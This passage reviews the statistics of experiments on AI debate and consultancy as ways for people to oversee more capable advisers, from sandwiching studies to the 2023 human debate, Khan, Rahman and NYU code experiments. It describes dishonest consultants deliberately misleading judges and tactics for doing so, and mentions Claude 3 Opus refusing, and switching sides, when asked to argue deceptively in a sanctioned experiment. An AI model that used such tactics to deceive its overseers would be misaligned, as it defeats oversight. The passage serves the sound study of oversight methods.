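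In a logistic regression of correctness on the number of messages, each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer (odds ratio 0.93, p = 0.016). At that rate, five more messages correspond to a drop in accuracy from 75% to about 68%. Judges who sent more than one message were also less accurate (p = 0.042), as were judges who reset the conversation at least once (p = 0.039).

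The original group had repeated the experiment with a stronger model and shared that data too. The pattern on MMLU was stronger in the repeat, with an average of 3.61 messages before correct answers and 5.80 before wrong ones, and an odds ratio of 0.85 per message. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no significant relationship in either dataset. The averages in the original dataset were almost identical, at 4.53 and 4.54 messages.

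Recchia and colleagues suggest that the MMLU judges largely answered the questions they already knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. A person using this strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone without catching any of the model's mistakes.

A rough calculation shows that deferring to the model when unsure could account for the whole result. Suppose a judge either knows an answer for certain or has no idea. With four options per question, a judge who scores 57.2% unaided knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If the judge instead accepts the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, total accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The judges scored 75.4%.

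The close match is partly luck. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people couldn't answer, and it may have done better in conversation than when it had to pick a letter immediately. Still, judges could have scored 75% without clever cross-examination. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, which is 5 points below the actual score, but the calculation makes less sense there because judges had no prior knowledge of the stories. Checking quotations against the text may have helped them, although an overseer can do that only when there is a text.

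### Could harder questions explain the pattern?

The reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues has its own statistical weakness, because its tests treat the 399 MMLU sessions as independent although they came from four people and 100 questions. The comparison of judges who sent more than one message with the rest would no longer be significant if the true variance were only 8% larger than the test assumes. For the difference in average messages, the threshold is about 60%. The corresponding difference in the replication would remain significant even after a sixfold increase in variance, so it is the better evidence. The original figures also have a small discrepancy at 75.4% accuracy, where the printed averages and standard deviations give a t-value of about 2.95 rather than the reported 2.51, but this doesn't change the direction of the result.

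Question difficulty is a more serious problem. People may talk longer about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Longer conversations could then go with lower accuracy overall even if talking helped on every kind of question, as in these invented data:

| | Short conversations | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 144 of 160 correct (90%) | 38 of 40 correct (95%) |
| Hard questions | 20 of 40 correct (50%) | 96 of 160 correct (60%) |
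| All questions | 164 of 200 correct (82%) | 134 of 200 correct (67%) |

Long conversations raise accuracy by 5 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, but they look harmful in the bottom row because judges mostly use them for hard questions. Difficulty alone could therefore produce the correlation that Recchia and colleagues found. Their explanation also involves difficulty, since a judge who knows the answer has little reason to chat, but they also claim that judges who didn't know the answer accepted the assistant's.

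Judges who sent no messages were highly accurate, which supports the first half of that explanation, because they can only have used their own knowledge or guessed. The message counts provide little evidence about the second half. Testing it would require splitting the sessions by whether the model's direct answer was right, as Recchia and colleagues did in their later trials.

The existing transcripts could still help separate question difficulty from the effect of talking. Each question went to four judges, so an analyst could compare judges who talked longer about a question with those who talked less about the same one. This would remove differences in difficulty that affect all judges, but not differences in what each judge knew. With 100 questions, the estimate might also be too imprecise to be very useful.

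### A larger test on the same kind of question

Hard questions don't always lead to long conversations. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people online to answer MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, partly alone and partly with a chatbot. In pilot studies, they noticed that university-level mathematics was too hard for most participants, who tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. So it is risky to assume that difficulty lengthened the conversations in the 2022 experiment, although the Surge judges may have been more persistent.

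Chang and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots, the strong GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and compared the results with those of the model alone. The comparison depended heavily on how they questioned the model. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o alone was right 49% of the time when it had to reply with a single letter and 85% when it could answer freely. People using GPT-4o scored 70% to 73%, which was better than the model's single-letter score but worse than its free-answer score.

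When GPT-4o could answer freely, it was significantly more accurate than people using it on all five question sets except moral reasoning. People using Llama-3.1-8b were not significantly less accurate than Llama alone on any of the five. This fits the idea that people add more to a weak model than to a strong one, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The simplest version of the model in the 2022 experiment also had to pick a multiple-choice answer immediately, so the judges' 10-point advantage over the strongest version is the fairer comparison.

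Chang and colleagues also found that people who did worse than the model had often not received a correct answer from it. They looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had left out part of the question or asked a slightly different one.

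## Nineteen participants in the 2023 human debate experiment

The assistant in the 2022 sandwiching experiment made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead the judges. A year later, Michael and colleagues gave judges advisers who sometimes deliberately argued for the wrong answer. They wanted the strongest debaters available, so they used people instead of a language model for their main comparison.

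Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set that Bowman and colleagues had used, but this time the judges couldn't open the story at all. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right. Judges chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

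A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation from the story. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant, working alone, could write and quote twice as much. Judges could ask questions after every round and decided when to stop. Judges started with almost no idea of the answer. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

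| | Sessions | Correct (reconstructed) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 68 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% |

Judges did 10 points better with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues detected no difference when GPT-4 played both roles, but that comparison was small. The 95% interval for GPT-4 debate minus GPT-4 consultancy runs from about −15 to +10 points, so debate could have been much worse than consultancy or nearly as beneficial as it appeared with human debaters.

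### One judgment from the threshold

The percentages almost determine the number of correct answers. For the 96 consultancies, only 71 correct answers would round to 74%, but for the 154 debates, either 129 or 130 would round to 84%. A separate table gives the share of wrong sessions that involved each type of judge error, and those shares fit 24 wrong debates and 25 wrong consultancies (13% is 3 of 24, and 52% is 13 of 25). That leaves 130 correct debates and 71 correct consultancies. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) have deposited the data in the university's archive, so readers can check this reconstruction directly.

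The test of proportions starts by pooling the two groups, which gives 201 correct answers out of 250, or 80.4%. If both protocols had that accuracy, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) = 5.2 percentage points

The observed difference is 10.5 points, or 2.03 standard errors, and the p-value is 0.043. Small changes to the data or the test move the p-value above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

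| Data and test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed counts, pooled test | 0.043 |
| One correct debate judgment changed to wrong | 0.059 |
| One wrong consultancy judgment changed to correct | 0.066 |
| Original counts, variance estimated separately for each protocol | 0.051 |
| Original counts, with a continuity correction | 0.063 |

The continuity correction adjusts for counts being whole numbers. Some statistical software applies it by default, so another analyst could have entered the same data and reported a non-significant result.

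An appendix table lists 155 human debates instead of 154. The main analysis probably used 154, because the total of 413 sessions requires that number. If there was an extra debate, including it would make the p-value 0.040 if the judge got it right and 0.056 if the judge got it wrong.

Debate may still help. A p-value of 0.059 is almost as much evidence as one of 0.043, and the best estimate is a benefit of about 10 points. But calling the result "significant" makes it sound much firmer than it is, because the 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 21 points, so the protocol could be anything from useless to very valuable.

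The estimate is also likely to be too high, for the reason Gelman and Carlin describe. With this many sessions, only differences of about 10 points or more can reach significance. If debate added 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect the benefit about 15% of the time, and the significant estimates would average about 13 points. Even a true benefit of 10 points would give a significant result less than half the time. To detect a 10-point benefit 80% of the time, researchers would need roughly 250 sessions with each protocol, and more if judges benefit unequally.

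Chance also affected the consultancy score because consultants were randomly assigned to defend the right or wrong answer. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If about half of the 96 sessions had a dishonest consultant, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. A random split of 54 dishonest and 42 honest sessions would therefore lower consultancy accuracy by nearly 2 points compared with an even split. In their later experiment, Khan and colleagues removed this noise by calculating accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultancies and averaging the two.

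### Two judges who were never wrong

The top two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. David Rein identifies the top two in a forum comment (*All of David Rein's Comments + Replies*) as himself and Julian Michael, who both co-wrote the study.

Perfect records can arise by luck. If nine equally skilled judges had each judged 17 debates with 84% accuracy, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was always right, and about a 9% chance that two or more were. So the two records suggest real differences in skill but don't prove them. Still, these two people judged 36 debates, nearly a quarter of the total, and noticeably raised the headline accuracy. The other judges were right in 94 of 118 debates, or 80%.

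Comparing that 80% with the 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because the 80% excludes the two best debate judges while the 74% still includes their consultancy sessions. This exclusion shrinks the apparent benefit of debate, whereas removing the two best unaided judges from the 2022 experiment tended to inflate the assistant's benefit. A better check would remove all six researchers from both protocols, since that rule doesn't depend on anyone's score.

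Some judges are more accurate than others whatever the protocol, and if they judge a larger share of the sessions with one protocol, that protocol will look better than it is. This could have happened here because the mix of judges differed between protocols. Michael and Rein judged 23% of the debates. Suppose they had judged only 10% of the consultancies and were 20 points more accurate than everyone else in both. Those last two figures are invented, but they would make debate look almost 3 points better than it was, about a quarter of the reported benefit.

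Judges can also differ in how much they gain from having a second debater. Someone who tends to believe whoever is speaking may gain more than a good cross-examiner does, and an equal mix of judges doesn't remove that variation.

### What the mixed-effects model controls for

Michael and colleagues addressed both kinds of difference in Appendix D of their paper. They fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to all four conditions together:

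log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b(protocol) + u(judge) + u(judge, protocol)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 84%, for example, means odds of about 5.4 to 1 and log-odds of 1.7. The first two terms, which are the same for every judge, give the accuracy of a typical judge in human debates and the change from human debate to each other condition. The term u(judge) is a random effect for general skill, and u(judge, protocol) acts as a random slope, letting a judge be better or worse with one protocol than general skill would predict.

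The model estimates b₀ at 1.8 and the effect of switching to human consultancy at −0.7 (p = 0.0487). The table converts the published estimates into percentages, which are easier to read. Its last column gives the range that would contain about two thirds of judges if their skills follow the normal distributions the model assumes.

| | Effect on log-odds | p-value against human debate | Typical judge | Two thirds of judges |
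|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 0 | n/a | 86% | 79% to 90% |
| Human consultancy | −0.7 | 0.0487 | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| GPT-4 debate | −0.5 | 0.2646 | 79% | 60% to 90% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 0.0 | 0.9435 | 86% | 52% to 97% |

The typical judge scores 11 points higher with human debate than with human consultancy, so accounting for who judged barely changes the estimated benefit. The estimates also imply that about one judge in ten would do better with consultancy, but a panel of this size cannot measure such variation precisely. The 76 sessions with GPT-4 consultants amount to four per judge if all nineteen took part equally, which is very little evidence for the very wide spread in the bottom row.

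Michael and colleagues don't say how they calculated the p-value. If they used the usual z-test, the more cautious t-test with 18 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of participants) would give about 0.06. The model's agreement with the simple test therefore gives some reassurance about the mix of judges, but it doesn't move the result any further from the significance threshold.

The model also has no term for the debaters. Nineteen people filled all the roles, so the same consultants and debaters appeared repeatedly. Consultancy scored lower mainly because dishonest consultants succeeded in roughly 19 sessions. If two or three skilled liars were responsible for most of those successes, the result depends heavily on their skill, and adding judges wouldn't fix that. A model with random effects for debaters could estimate how much they differed, although the small number of debaters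 would limit its precision too.

The analysis also has no term for stories or questions, even though some questions shared a story and some went to more than one judge. The appendix reports no clear sign that outcomes clustered by story or question, but each question came up only about one and a half times per protocol on average, so moderate clustering would have been hard to see. Increasing the variance of the estimated effect by just over 1% would raise the p-value from 0.0487 to above 0.05.

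### The debates started first

The model doesn't include session date, and the protocols ran at different times. Data collection lasted from February to August 2023. Michael and colleagues developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 debaters in July, so they collected human debates for months before the first consultancy. Participants also joined and left as the team hired people in spring and summer.

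The resulting bias could favour either debate or consultancy. By the time the team began regular feedback sessions, participants already had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultants, which would favour debate. But everyone who judged a consultancy in June could have had months of practice at judging arguments about these stories, and the feedback sessions then concentrated on consultancy and GPT-4. Both factors would favour consultancy.

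The feedback also helped participants deceive judges. They learned that a dishonest consultant could claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, while judges learned to ask for specific passages and confront the consultant with a rival account of the plot. Consultancy in August may therefore have been quite different from consultancy in June.

Controlling for judge identity cannot correct for this, because the same judge may be better in August than in March. A simple check would be to compare the consultancies only with human debates held from June onwards. This would reduce precision somewhat but remove the largest difference in timing. Randomly assigning each new session to a protocol would have been better still. According to the paper, conditions were not perfectly controlled because of limited engineering time, participant availability and limited foresight.

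### Researchers on both sides of the debate

All of the study's authors except Samuel Bowman debated and judged, and they had practised in the pilot studies. They knew what the experiment was meant to show, and every judge could see whether a session was a debate or a consultancy. A researcher who expected debate to work might unintentionally read debates a little more patiently. As consultants, the researchers might also have tried unusually hard to lie convincingly, since they had designed consultancy as a worst case.

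Michael and colleagues hid participants' identities until the end of each session. This would have stopped a judge from simply trusting a colleague, although people who work together can often recognise each other's writing. The feedback form asked participants to guess who else had been in the debate, which could be used to check how well the anonymity worked.

Valentine, who worked on the experiment by Khan and colleagues, reports an unpublished check on the judges' side of this problem, in which his team gave the human transcripts to a GPT-4 judge. GPT-4 was also more accurate with debates than with consultancies, and its verdicts matched the human judges' verdicts more often on debates. It had no stake in the hypothesis and hadn't gained practice over the summer, so debate's advantage probably doesn't come only from the human judges' expectations or experience. But the transcripts came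 from the same debaters and the same months, and Valentine gives no figures. GPT-4 may also have been trained on the stories, which are old enough to be freely available online.

### The dispute over the effect size

Soon after habryka (2023) shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *Debate helps supervise human experts*, one commenter objected that the gap between 74% and 84% was hardly "promising" and suggested reading it as a negative result in disguise. The commenter pointed to the wide error bars and the number of possible comparisons. Four conditions make six pairs, and only one pair differed significantly in accuracy (p = 0.04). A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

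Michael replied that the primary comparison had always been between human debate and human consultancy, because the team expected the two to diverge as debaters became stronger. If so, no correction is necessary, though outsiders would need a dated analysis plan to confirm that the comparison was chosen in advance. When to stop collecting data raises a similar question, because the team collected as much as practical limits allowed. That is harmless if nobody looked at the p-value when deciding whether to continue.

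The commenter also suspected that academic incentives would have led the team to present any result as positive. The group's record counts against this. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), written by a member of the same team, reported finding no benefit from single-turn debate, and Bowman later added that a two-turn version had also failed. Judges in those experiments had a short time to skim the story, and the debaters could rebut each other at most once.

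Michael also argued that an experiment like this was likely to miss a real benefit. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, so the sample was bound to be small. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes half an hour to read, and he expected debate to help more when the gap in knowledge is larger. A persistent judge can also learn a lot by questioning a lone consultant, which makes consultancy a stronger baseline than it sounds.

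These are sensible reasons not to give up on debate after a null result, but they are weaker as a defence of a positive one, because low power also makes the 10-point estimate more likely to be exaggerated. The argument about larger gaps in knowledge is a prediction that this experiment didn't test, because every judge faced the same kind of gap. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by one of the experimenters, presents the result as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough debaters, but acknowledges that it comes from a single domain.

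Rein defended the result differently. He thought careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but the mistakes in consultancies were harder to prevent, and he guessed that debate accuracy could reach at least 90%. The team's error analysis partly supports him. In 8 of the 24 wrong debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. If one more round had corrected all eight, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. In 13 of the 25 wrong consultancies, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and extra patience might not have helped.

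But the researchers classified only the sessions that ended in a wrong answer, and they knew which protocol each came from. Some judges presumably also stopped early and were right. Another round might have led a few of them to switch to a wrong answer, and those losses would have to be subtracted from the eight gains.

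## Hired judges and debates written by language models

In the 2023 human debate experiment, the researchers served as judges and debaters, and the debates began months before the consultancies. Khan and colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment published in 2024 by hiring outside judges, having language models write the arguments, and running the protocols side by side. Judges again answered questions about a hidden story.

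### Twenty-one judges and 47 questions

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a training phase. They screened candidates by how often each agreed with the others and how well each explained their decisions. This did not require the answer key, so an organisation could screen overseers the same way even if nobody knew the right answers. But such screening narrows the population, because when most judges are right, those who often disagree with the majority are usually less accurate. The 21 who remained probably varied less than the original 30.

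GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of it picked the most persuasive. The debate and consultancy protocols both ran for three rounds and allowed 900 words in total, so a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater. Each protocol had a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds.

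The main test began in December 2023 and took four weeks. It used 21 judges and 47 questions, each from a different story, and Khan and colleagues collected 953 of a possible 987 sessions. Nearly every judge therefore answered nearly every question once, and each judge had about 11 sessions in each of the four conditions. This is very close to the counterbalanced design described earlier.

Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The difference was significant for the static versions (p = 0.001) and just significant for the interactive ones (p = 0.048). Accuracy was the same in static and interactive debates, so letting judges ask questions didn't help.

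### Allowing for repeated judges and questions

The published chart shows 95% confidence intervals, but its caption doesn't specify whether they account for repeated judges and questions. The p-values appear to come from a test that treats all sessions as independent. With about 238 sessions per condition and 88% accuracy in debates, such a test gives p = 0.001 if accuracy in static consultancy is about 76.5%, and p = 0.048 if accuracy in interactive consultancy is about 81.5%. Those two accuracies average 79%, close to the reported 78%.

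The table also includes the variation assumed in the earlier examples, where the benefit of debate has a standard deviation of 8 points between judges and 10 points between questions.

| Debate minus consultancy | Difference (points) | Standard error, independent sessions | Standard error with judge and question variation | 95% interval with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 11.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3 to 20 |
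| Interactive | 6.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | −2 to 15 |
| Both together | 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3 to 17 |

The overall benefit is robust, and so is the static one, which would stay significant until the true variance was nearly three times the value assumed under independence. The interactive result would lose significance if the variance were only 2% above that value. The two differences are only 5 points apart, about one standard error, so these results don't show that debate works in one version and fails in the other.

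The judges' mistakes also overlapped less than in the 2022 sandwiching experiment. If six judges were each 88% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 99% of the time. When Khan and colleagues combined up to six verdicts on each question and weighted them by confidence, debate accuracy reached 95% to 98%. Some questions were harder than others, but there was no large group of questions that every judge got wrong.

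An appendix reports that judges' scores varied more with consultancy than with debate, mainly because of the sessions with dishonest consultants. This could mean that debate protects weaker judges, but the evidence is weak because each judge had only about 11 sessions with a dishonest consultant. Even if every judge had the same two-thirds chance of being right in each of those sessions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points by chance.

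The 60% accuracy of unaided judges comes from a separate experiment in January 2024, with 24 questions and 480 judgments. Its standard error is 2.2 points if all the judgments are independent. But some answers are easier to guess than others. If this makes accuracy vary between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 4.6 points. The 28-point gain from debate is still too large to be explained by this error and the change of questions.

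Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments before the main test, changing the models, prompts and word limits as they went. Six of the seven included both protocols, and debate did better in all six, on 128 questions in total. The main result is therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky choice of 47 questions. However, the judges came from the same small pool throughout, so these experiments can't show how other people would have done.

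### Judges recruited for their beliefs

The stories were obscure science fiction, so judges had no opinions about the answers. People who oversee AI systems will often have strong ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. One claim was that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients in hospital. They later extended the work to claims about climate change, and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

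The researchers surveyed 650 people on the recruitment site Prolific, shortlisted 158 and selected 68 as judges for the COVID-19 study. Half of the judges had mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after three rounds of argument.

Judges' accuracy in debates rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions, or from 283 correct verdicts to 314. Judges averaged 8.8 sessions each, so there were only about 51 of them, and the gain of 31 correct verdicts was less than one per judge. Final accuracy with consultancy was about 60%, which can be reconstructed from the reported differences between the protocols of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics.

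If all sessions were independent, the 10-point advantage of debate would have a p-value of about 0.002. But the debate and consultancy sessions weren't comparable, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

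Selection alone could account for much of the difference. If judges' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping the most accurate three quarters raises the average by about 4 points. Selecting for thoughtful engagement, which is only loosely related to accuracy, would more realistically raise it by 1 or 2 points. Practice could raise it further. Comparing the 51 people's debates with their own consultancies would remove the effect of selection, and randomising the order of the protocols would have kept practice from biasing the comparison.

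The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% was measured in the same people before and after each debate, which avoids the selection problem. But it doesn't isolate the effect of having two opposing debaters, because some judges might have corrected themselves after reading any relevant material or thinking again.

The judges' stated confidence improved less than their accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and rose from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more useful than a constant 50% after a debate and considerably worse after a consultancy.

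### How many claims?

With fewer than nine debates per person, repeated answers from the same judge reduce precision only slightly. If judges' general accuracy varies by 10 points, the design effect is about 1.4, and the 448 debates give about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

Clustering by claim may matter more. Each judge received at most 15 claims, matched to questions in the belief survey. The study's prompts list 13 such questions, including two about children's risk and two about plasma from recovered patients, so many of the claims probably concern the same few subjects. If the debates covered 50 claims and accuracy varied between claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the design effect from claims alone would be about 2.5. With 20 claims it would be about 5, leaving the equivalent of 90 independent sessions.

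That calculation is for debate accuracy alone. A comparison of protocols loses less precision if each claim appears equally often under both. The regressions include a random effect for each judge but none for claims, so their intervals apply at best to new people judging the same claims.

### Did debate help mainstream judges more?

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate helped mainstream judges most. The reported differences and odds ratios are enough to reconstruct approximate accuracies for both groups. The intervals below were calculated as if sessions were independent, so they are somewhat too narrow.

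| | Consultancy | Debate | Difference (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 56% of 227 | 71% of 232 | 15 | 6 to 24 | 0.001 |
| Sceptical judges | 64% of 221 | 69% of 216 | 5 | −4 to 14 | 0.30 |
| Difference between the groups | | | 10 | −2 to 23 | 0.10 |

Only the last row tests whether the effect of debate differs between mainstream judges and sceptics, and its result is inconclusive. The first two rows don't show that debate works for one group and not the other, because both are consistent with a benefit of 10 points for everyone.

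Rahman and colleagues ran this test properly, with a regression term that lets the protocol's effect depend on belief. The odds ratio was 1.55, meaning that debate multiplied a mainstream judge's odds of being right by 1.55 times as much as a sceptic's. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13), and they acknowledge that the result isn't significant. The abstract gives the two separate gains without this test, so people who read only the abstract will think the evidence is stronger than it is. The study would have needed about three times as many sessions to detect a 10-point difference between the groups 80% of the time.

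Mainstream and sceptical judges were about equally accurate with debate. The apparent difference comes from the consultancies, where mainstream judges did worse than sceptics (odds ratio 0.70, p = 0.11). There is no obvious reason why people with mainstream views would be easier to mislead about COVID-19, which also suggests that the difference is due to chance.

The separate regressions for the two protocols also controlled for different variables, political stance for consultancy and place of residence for debate. Residence was chosen partly by stepwise selection, which adds or drops variables according to how well they fit the data. The resulting p-values are hard to interpret because they don't account for this selection.

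The number of possible comparisons is another concern. For COVID-19 accuracy alone, a reader can compare verdicts before and after each protocol, for all judges and for each belief group (six comparisons); debate with consultancy, for the same three sets of judges (three); and mainstream judges with sceptics, under each protocol (two). The direct test of the subgroup difference brings the total to twelve. If nothing had any effect and the twelve tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The real chance is lower because the tests share data, but calibration and climate change add more comparisons.

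### When the consultant disagrees with the judge

Researchers can also split consultancies by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. This comparison is easy to misread, because a gap between the two groups will appear even if judges have no particular bias towards their own beliefs.

The consultant argued for a random side and so agreed with the judge about half the time. Suppose judges started with 63% accuracy and switched to the consultant's answer in a quarter of disagreements, regardless of who was right. Their accuracy would stay at 63% when the consultant agreed with them but fall to 57% when the consultant disagreed, because judges who start out mostly right would switch from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Overall accuracy would be 60%, the same as the actual consultancy figure.

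Occasional deference to a random adviser is therefore enough to explain that figure, and part of debate's 10-point advantage comes from how consultancy works. Also splitting the sessions by belief leaves only about 112 in each group, which gives an interval of about ±13 points for the difference between two groups.

### A project that stopped after two pilots

A group at New York University set out to test debate where the judge lacks a skill rather than access to a document. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the judges had never programmed. They saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to pick the correct output. They could question the models and use a search engine.

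Each pilot had five judges, all of whom had worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. Each judge did two debates and two consultancies, and each pilot used only four questions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot (easier code, GPT-4-Turbo) | 8 of 10 correct | 10 of 10 correct |
| Second pilot (harder code, Claude 3 Opus) | 8 of 10 correct | 9 of 10 correct |
| Both pilots | 16 of 20 correct | 19 of 20 correct |

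Debate scored 15 points lower. Even if all 40 sessions are independent, the interval for that difference runs from about −37 to +7 (p = 0.34). Both wrong debates in the first pilot were about the same function, so debate might have had a perfect score with a different fourth question.

The team stopped mainly because the models were bad at lying. On easy questions, GPT-4-Turbo defended wrong answers with vague talk about metaphor and abstraction. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if the prompt hinted at deception, and sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but on those the models defending the correct answer also made too many mistakes. Judges made little use of the search engine, so the debates rarely depended on facts the judges could check.

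The postmortem argues that the high accuracy in consultancy suggests the test was invalid, because a test of oversight needs an adviser capable of misleading people. It therefore doesn't treat the result as a negative one for debate.

The published averages support the claim that the models were unconvincing. In the second pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.625% with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall, which is possible only if eight consultants were honest and two dishonest. The same calculation for the first pilot gives five of each. Judges resisted all seven dishonest consultants, and the one wrong verdict followed a session with an honest consultant. The people in the 2023 experiment deceived the judge 40% of the time. If these consultants had been equally persuasive, the probability of all seven failing would have been about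 3%.

### How abandoned projects skew the record

The reason for stopping is sensible, but applying it as a general rule would favour debate. Low accuracy in consultancy makes a task look like a valid test and makes debate look better by comparison. If researchers publish results only from tasks on which consultants fool people, debate will beat consultancy in the published results even if debate has no advantage across all tasks.

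Suppose researchers try ten tasks. On five of them, debate beats a lone adviser by 10 points because lone advisers lie well on those tasks. On the other five, debate trails by 10 points because lone advisers don't lie well and the second debater only adds confusion. The average difference across all ten tasks is zero. If the second five never get past the pilot stage, the published average is +10, even though every reported result is accurate.

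Random assignment and larger samples within each study can't correct this, because the bias comes from which studies exist. Researchers could decide in advance how often a dishonest consultant must succeed for a task to qualify, and check this in a pilot without debates. They could then publish the tasks that failed the check. They would also need to narrow their conclusion to say that debate helps when a lone adviser can deceive the judge. That would still be useful to know, because future systems may lie much better than GPT-4-Turbo did.

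Small pilots are also a poor basis for abandoning a protocol. If debate had a true accuracy of 88% and consultancy 78%, debate would still score lower in about 18% of pilots with ten sessions of each. The NYU team had better grounds for stopping than its scores, because it had read the transcripts and seen what the models were doing. It also published an account of the project. When a team drops a project without writing it up, outsiders cannot tell whether it stopped because the task was invalid or because the result was unwelcome.

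### Do these studies replicate one another?

Most comparisons of debate and consultancy with human judges have given debate an advantage of about 10 points.

| Study | Task | Judges | Debaters | Debate minus consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | 19 participants in all roles | People | 10 |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden story | Same group | GPT-4 | −2 |
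| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story | 21 hired judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 10 |
| NYU code pilots | Output of computer code | 5 hired judges per pilot | GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | −15 |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 68 for consultancy, 51 of them for debate | GPT-4o | 10 |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar subjects | 172 online participants | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 |

The four positive results are closer together than their margins of error would suggest, even if the true benefit were the same in all four, so some of that agreement must be luck.

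The experiment by Khan and colleagues is the closest to a true replication of the human debates of 2023. It used the same collection of stories and the same kind of question, with different judges and a better design, and found the same benefit. The judges also made similar mistakes. In 2023, just over half of their wrong answers in consultancies came from failing to get crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and Khan and colleagues found the same failure in 74% of the consultancies their judges got wrong. Together, the two experiments make it quite likely that a second debater helps people answer questions about a text they can't see.

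The negative result for GPT-4 in 2023 doesn't contradict this, because its interval ran from −15 to +10, and Khan and colleagues used a newer model and selected the most persuasive of 16 arguments. But those models are now several generations old, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people would judge debates between current ones.

Outside the hidden-text setting, the evidence is much weaker. Khan and colleagues themselves found that debates between GPT-4 models didn't help a weaker model, Claude 2, on questions with no hidden text, and Kenton and colleagues later reported little or no benefit for model judges on similar tasks. With human judges, the COVID-19 study found an advantage for debate, but it confounds the protocol with practice and selection. The study by Carro and colleagues doesn't reuse judges, but its interval runs from −6 to +24.

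The studies are also not fully independent. Samuel Bowman worked on the 2023 experiment, the experiment by Khan and colleagues, and the code pilots, whose judges came from the Khan experiment. This overlap probably improved the experiments, since each team knew what had gone wrong before. But it also means that the two well-matched positive results come from overlapping groups of researchers, who chose the same stories and baseline.

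## Randomised trials of simple assistance for judges

Most of the debate experiments used consultancy with a randomly assigned answer as the baseline. In ordinary use, people see the model's own answer, which is usually correct, and it is unclear whether checking it makes them more accurate than simply accepting it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two preregistered randomised trials. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and picked questions so that it was right on exactly 75%.

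### Four questions and a chatbot

Study 1 had 192 participants, recruited through Prolific. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. GPT-3.5 had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

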